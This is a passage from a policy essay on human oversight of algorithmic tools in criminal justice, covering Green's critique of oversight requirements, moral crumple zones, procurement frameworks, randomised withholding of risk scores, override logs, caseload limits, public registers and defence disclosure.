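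Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, raises the different objection that such designs focus on the professional using the system and neglect the person whose life the decision affects. A judge might reason more carefully while Farrow remained unable to understand or question the judge's decision. This criticism is fair for a pause or an on-screen warning, but it applies less to recorded answers. If the judge wrote "release" before opening the printout and "detain" afterwards, Farrow's lawyer could ask which of the nine facts had changed her mind, as long as the court kept both answers and let the defence see them.

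## Checks by institutions: testing, audit, disclosure and responsibility

A better interface helps only if an agency buys it, leaves its checks switched on and gives staff time to use them. The officer or judge who reviews the output usually has no control over these decisions. Several recent proposals therefore place duties on the agencies that use the tool and the companies that supply it, including a duty to show that human review works.

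### Green's argument

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word precisely. His argument against depending on such policies runs as follows:

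1. Governments permit risky tools on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The condition therefore makes flawed tools look safe, and it moves the blame for their errors to the people who use them.
4. Agencies should therefore have to justify a tool, and show that the oversight works, before they use it.

Officials and vendors defend these tools by saying that the people who use them still exercise their own judgment. New Jersey's courts stress that the PSA does not replace judicial discretion, and Northpointe has written that agencies should encourage staff to override COMPAS where appropriate.

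The claim that people cannot oversee the tools reliably is more debatable. Green supports it with research on automation bias and on American judges who overrode release recommendations, often to the disadvantage of Black defendants. He also describes a subtler problem, which is that risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public in simulated cases to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge could therefore spot every wrong score and still give too little weight to the job Farrow would lose if jailed.

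Later evidence is more mixed. The judge in Dane County did better than the PSA alone, unless one regards unnecessary bail as a fairly minor harm, and Angelova and colleagues found that some of the judges they studied did better than the algorithm. This weakens Green's generalisation but supports his conclusion, because if review works for some people with some tools, an agency has to test its own review to know whether it works.

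Green then argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad tool acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered public concern by calling it a "second opinion". He finds a similar contradiction in Loomis. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin hoped that COMPAS would improve sentencing, yet it upheld the defendant's sentence because the score had not changed it. A score that never changes a sentence cannot improve one. One could answer that a score may change the result in a close case without determining it by itself.

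These examples show how officials talk about their tools, but not what the officials would have done without the promise of human review. Some agencies might have bought the same software and offered no review.

### Proof before use

Green proposes that legislators ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. For any other tool, the agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the decision. Its suitability would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the tool has performed in rigorous, open tests.

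| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy tool | Mostly or only humans, with the tool where research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| More trustworthy tool | Mostly or only the tool | Mostly or only humans, with the tool where research shows a benefit |

A bail judge has to balance several aims, and the PSA barely predicted missed court dates in Dane County, so under Green's table the judge would probably decide bail alone.

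If a combination of person and software looks promising, the agency would test the two together and not just the software. Volunteers would first use the tool in a laboratory, where researchers can find obvious problems cheaply, and then working judges or officers would do the same. If the tool improved their decisions and they could oversee it, the agency would publish its case for using the tool and ask the public or an elected body for approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018. A city department must report on the technology's proposed uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report in public before approving or rejecting the plan.

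Critics can reply that accuracy is not the only reason to have a human decide. If a conviction must come from someone who can condemn the defendant and answer for the verdict, that reason still holds when an experiment shows that the person adds errors. Green accepts part of this argument. He cites Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgment, and in his table he removes the tool and keeps the person where the tool is poorly suited to the decision. The argument also applies only if the person actually exercises judgment. An officer who approves 99 recommendations after five seconds each adds neither accuracy nor judgment, so a test before use should measure how much the tool influences reviewers as well as their errors.

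A more practical objection is that Green demands proof from anyone who wants to introduce a tool but none from anyone who wants to keep the present system. Judges without a tool also jail people who would have come to court, and any delay in improving the system harms those people. Green answers that an agency can try other reforms in the meantime. That is true, but a fair comparison would hold those reforms and existing practice to the same standard as the tool.

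Public approval is also a limited check, because it cannot establish that a tool is fair. Most voters who elect a city council will never face a bail hearing, and they may welcome a tool that makes them feel safer at the expense of defendants. A vote does make clear who adopted the tool, which helps when something goes wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the person's expense. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, although a light on the control panel had led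 them to think that an open valve was closed.

Green sees the same pattern in the Detroit police's arrest of Robert Williams. The companies behind the face recognition system blamed the investigation. The police chief did too, after the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put a poorly tested tool into use.

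The term does not fit every officer who takes the blame. A detective who could have cleared a suspect with a phone call had control over whether to make it. The term fits better when a custody officer has 100 recommendations to review in a morning and cannot see the evidence behind them. Responsibility should therefore follow control, so who is responsible will depend on the failure.

| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer |
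| --- | --- |
| The officer had time and contrary evidence but ignored it | Officer |
| The officer had two minutes per case or could not see the evidence | Agency |
| Managers switched off a check or used the tool for an untested purpose | Agency |
| The company hid a defect or overstated the tool's accuracy | Vendor |
| The software deleted drafts that would have revealed the source of an error | Vendor for the design, agency for accepting it |

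American law often places responsibility first on the officer. Under the main federal civil rights statute, a person who is wrongly arrested can sue the officer, though the officer may have qualified immunity. To win damages from the city, the person must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A written rule requiring corroboration can therefore protect the city in court even if detectives ignore it, unless the plaintiff can prove that ignoring it was the custom.

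Vendors can be even harder to hold liable. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), British MPs and peers objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. They want responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. But an officer, an agency and a vendor can often all prevent the same wrongful arrest, and each can then blame the others. The agency could compensate the suspect in full and then recover the vendor's share under their contract, so that the suspect would not have to work out whose mistake it was.

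### The Council's framework

That arrangement depends on the contract, which an agency has to negotiate before it buys anything, so the Council on Criminal Justice treats procurement as a safety net. In October 2025, its task force on AI published principles under which AI in criminal justice should be safe and reliable, confidential and secure, effective and helpful, fair and just, and democratic and accountable. The Council's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (March 2026) turns these general aims into steps for an agency.

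The agency begins by defining its problem and asking whether something other than AI would solve it. It then classifies the tool's risk and likely benefit. Any tool that influences arrest, bail, sentencing or parole counts as a substantial risk, and the Council advises against buying such a tool if the likely benefit is low. If the benefit is substantial, the agency should negotiate performance standards, audit rights and a right to terminate the contract. It should also commission validation by experts who work for neither the agency nor the vendor. The agency then runs a pilot with success criteria set in advance, and formally decides at the end whether to continue or stop. It should reassess a substantial-risk tool every year.

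The task force includes AI developers, and Microsoft is among its funders, but the framework still tells agencies not to rely on vendors' claims alone. Its requirements for human review are weaker. It prohibits systems that make decisions about liberty "without the possibility of substantial human review", so a tool could avoid the ban if officers were able to review its outputs but never did. The Council's definition of meaningful oversight includes sufficient time, but the implementation steps set no minimum.

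The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the framework to AI-drafted police reports, prison classification and public defenders' use of general-purpose AI. The cases are hypothetical, so they can help an official think through a purchase but provide no evidence that agencies using the framework make better decisions.

*Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Michigan was due to start piloting a prisoner classification system, developed with Recidiviz, on 1 December 2026. The state will test it at selected men's prisons before deciding whether to use it more widely. Officials expect its predictions of violence to be about 30 per cent more accurate, but their announcement did not explain the figure. It might mean that the system identifies 13 future attackers where the old one identified 10, or that it makes seven mistakes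 where the old one made 10. Either would measure only the software's performance. To learn whether oversight works, Michigan would also have to measure how many wrong classifications its staff correct and how many correct ones they wrongly change.

### Withholding outputs at random

Researchers in Dane County and Utah measured the influence of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) by hiding it from judges in randomly chosen cases. A court could make this a permanent practice to keep measuring that influence.

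The number of cases this test takes depends on the share of scores the court hides. Suppose judges agree with the score 70 per cent of the time when it is hidden, and the court wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 80 per cent agreement when they see it. If the court hides half the scores, it needs about 580 cases, or three weeks of hearings at 40 a day. If it hides one in ten, it needs about 1,800 cases, but only about 180 defendants go before a judge who has no score. Measuring each judge separately would take that many cases per judge.

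If nobody has shown that a risk score helps, hiding it from judges in randomly chosen cases deprives no defendant of a known benefit, and the score may be doing harm that the court would otherwise never discover. Some people will still object that chance should not decide what a judge knows about a defendant. That objection is stronger for a tool such as VioGén, where hiding a warning could lead to a woman's death. Officers using VioGén could instead record their own risk level before seeing the software's, and the woman could receive the protection set for the higher of the two. This would show how far officers moved towards the software's rating without leaving any woman less protected than she is now, although it would require more patrols.

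### Counting overrides by person and by group

An override log costs much less than an experiment. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that agencies record every override with the operator's reason, and publish how often operators override the tool and why. Operators should also record their reasons for agreeing with the tool, so that overriding it does not take more effort than agreeing.

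Regulators can also misread how often staff agree with an AI's outputs. Green notes that some European guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. If an agency responded by expecting staff to override one output in ten, they would probably do so, but they might override the wrong ones.

Comparing override rates between groups is more useful. Suppose a judge overrides a recommendation of release for 12 of 60 Black defendants and 6 of 60 white ones. The rates are 20 and 10 per cent, but with so few cases the gap could easily be due to chance. If ten judges together produced the same rates, with 120 overrides among 600 Black defendants and 60 among 600 white ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A court can therefore detect a disparity across its judges long before it has enough cases to fairly accuse one of them. It should then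 compare defendants with similar charges and records, since the groups may differ in ways that the score leaves out.

### A limit on cases per reviewer

Overrides and experiments reveal a problem after it has begun, whereas a caseload limit is meant to prevent one. The department first measures how long a careful check takes. The limit is then:

outputs per shift = reviewers × minutes each has for review ÷ minutes per check

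If 30 officers each have half an hour per shift to check drafted reports, and each check takes ten minutes, a department can check 90 drafts in a shift. If the software produces 140, officers must write the other 50 reports themselves or the department must find more time for checking. The managers who control staffing are responsible for ensuring this, so that an officer who runs out of time does not take the blame.

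Bail courts would find such a limit harder to apply, because defendants may wait in jail while the queue grows. The limit would require more judges or longer sittings. Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, so a court should test whether longer hearings change how judges use the score before paying for many of them.

### Registers and supervisors

A public register lists the tools an agency uses and, ideally, their purposes, vendors and test results. A defence lawyer who learned of a tool from the register could then ask whether police used it on a client. In 2022 a House of Lords committee recommended a mandatory register of the algorithms used by British public bodies. According to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*, the committee also suggested penalties for bodies that refused to comply.

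California's experience suggests that penalties or inspections might be necessary. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that state officials found they were using six high-risk systems, a year after they had reported using none. The six were not necessarily criminal justice tools, but a police force that reports its own systems could also leave some out. Under the EU's AI Act, police will register many high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see, so outsiders will not be able to notice omissions there.

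An independent supervisor could look for unregistered tools and inspect the logs of registered ones. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (October 2026) makes 29 recommendations, including provincial legislation, a public registry and a dedicated supervisory body. CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) reports that more than 1,400 people contributed. Until the supervisory body exists, the commission would give extra duties to Ontario's police inspector general and its police complaints agency. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) adds that the legislation would set mandatory risk categories and require an annual public report on police use of AI.

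The commission also wants guarantees of judicial independence. Publishing each judge's override rate might push judges to override about as often as their colleagues, which would defeat the purpose of having them decide. A court could avoid this by publishing only combined figures and showing each judge their own rate privately.

In Britain, JUSTICE's *AI in policing* proposes an independent body that would set standards for police AI in statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic science. Courts in England and Wales may take a breach of the regulator's code into account, so a similar code for AI would give defence lawyers a definite standard to cite. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, favours a single regulator for all AI. A general regulator would have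 more power over large vendors, but a specialist would be more likely to know that a witness who picks a lookalike from a lineup does little to confirm a face match.

### What the defence needs in order to object

Defence lawyers have the strongest reason to look for mistakes in a particular case, but many lack the means. Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence about forensic software such as face recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. The interviewees struggled to find experts and to learn how developers had built the software and how police had used it. They also met judges and jurors who accepted its results uncritically. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and public defenders are not neutral about prosecution evidence, but they are the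 people who would have to use any right to challenge it.

Disclosure solves only part of this. A lawyer who receives a face recognition system's source code but has no expert and only a week to prepare can do little with it. Facts about the case are often more useful. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the face search that had led to him, including the system's error rates, edited copies of the probe image and the full candidate list. With such a list, Farrow's lawyer could see that his client ranked only third and ask what police had done about the first two candidates.

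Ontario's commission wants more money for Legal Aid Ontario to respond to AI evidence. It also proposes a centre there to train lawyers, research AI issues and support test cases. According to So, the commission recommends a joint committee on rules for AI evidence because Canada's federal and provincial governments share responsibility for criminal justice. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that people be able to learn how AI affected their case, present new information and challenge the decision.

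All this has to happen early. Most American convictions follow guilty pleas, so many defendants never have a trial where a lawyer could cross-examine an expert. Farrow's bail hearing takes place the morning after his arrest. If his lawyer receives the nine facts behind his score a month later, Farrow may already have lost his job over a clerical error that the lawyer could have corrected in a minute.

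### Which checks exist and which have evidence behind them

| Check | Where it exists | Evidence about its effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial of the tool with its users | Dane County and Utah for the PSA; Manchester for Draft One | Found much smaller effects than promoters had suggested, or none |
| Random withholding | Dane County and Utah, as research | Measured influence of about 6 percentage points; no agency appears to do it routinely |
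| Override records | Catalan prisons, among others | No apparent test of whether they improve decisions |
| Caseload limit tied to AI review | Apparently nowhere | None |
| Public register | California's state government | First return listed no high-risk systems, the next listed six |
| Dedicated supervisor | Proposals in Ontario and Britain | None |
| Disclosure to the defence | *Arteaga* in New Jersey; California and Utah laws on drafted reports | Interviews suggest that lawyers also need time and experts |

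The easiest checks to adopt are supported by the least evidence. Policy documents seldom require such evidence, and none of those that Green surveyed required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using the algorithm. In Canada, the Ontario commission found that no government had passed laws or regulations on AI in policing or the criminal courts, so its recommendations remain proposals.

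An agency can evaluate a check while introducing it. A state with 20 probation offices could randomly choose ten to begin a caseload limit in January and have the rest begin in July. In June, officers in all 20 would review the same closed cases, without knowing which ones had been given wrong scores. If officers in the offices with the limit did no better at catching errors or leaving correct scores unchanged, the state could spend the money on something else, such as giving officers evidence not already reflected in the score.
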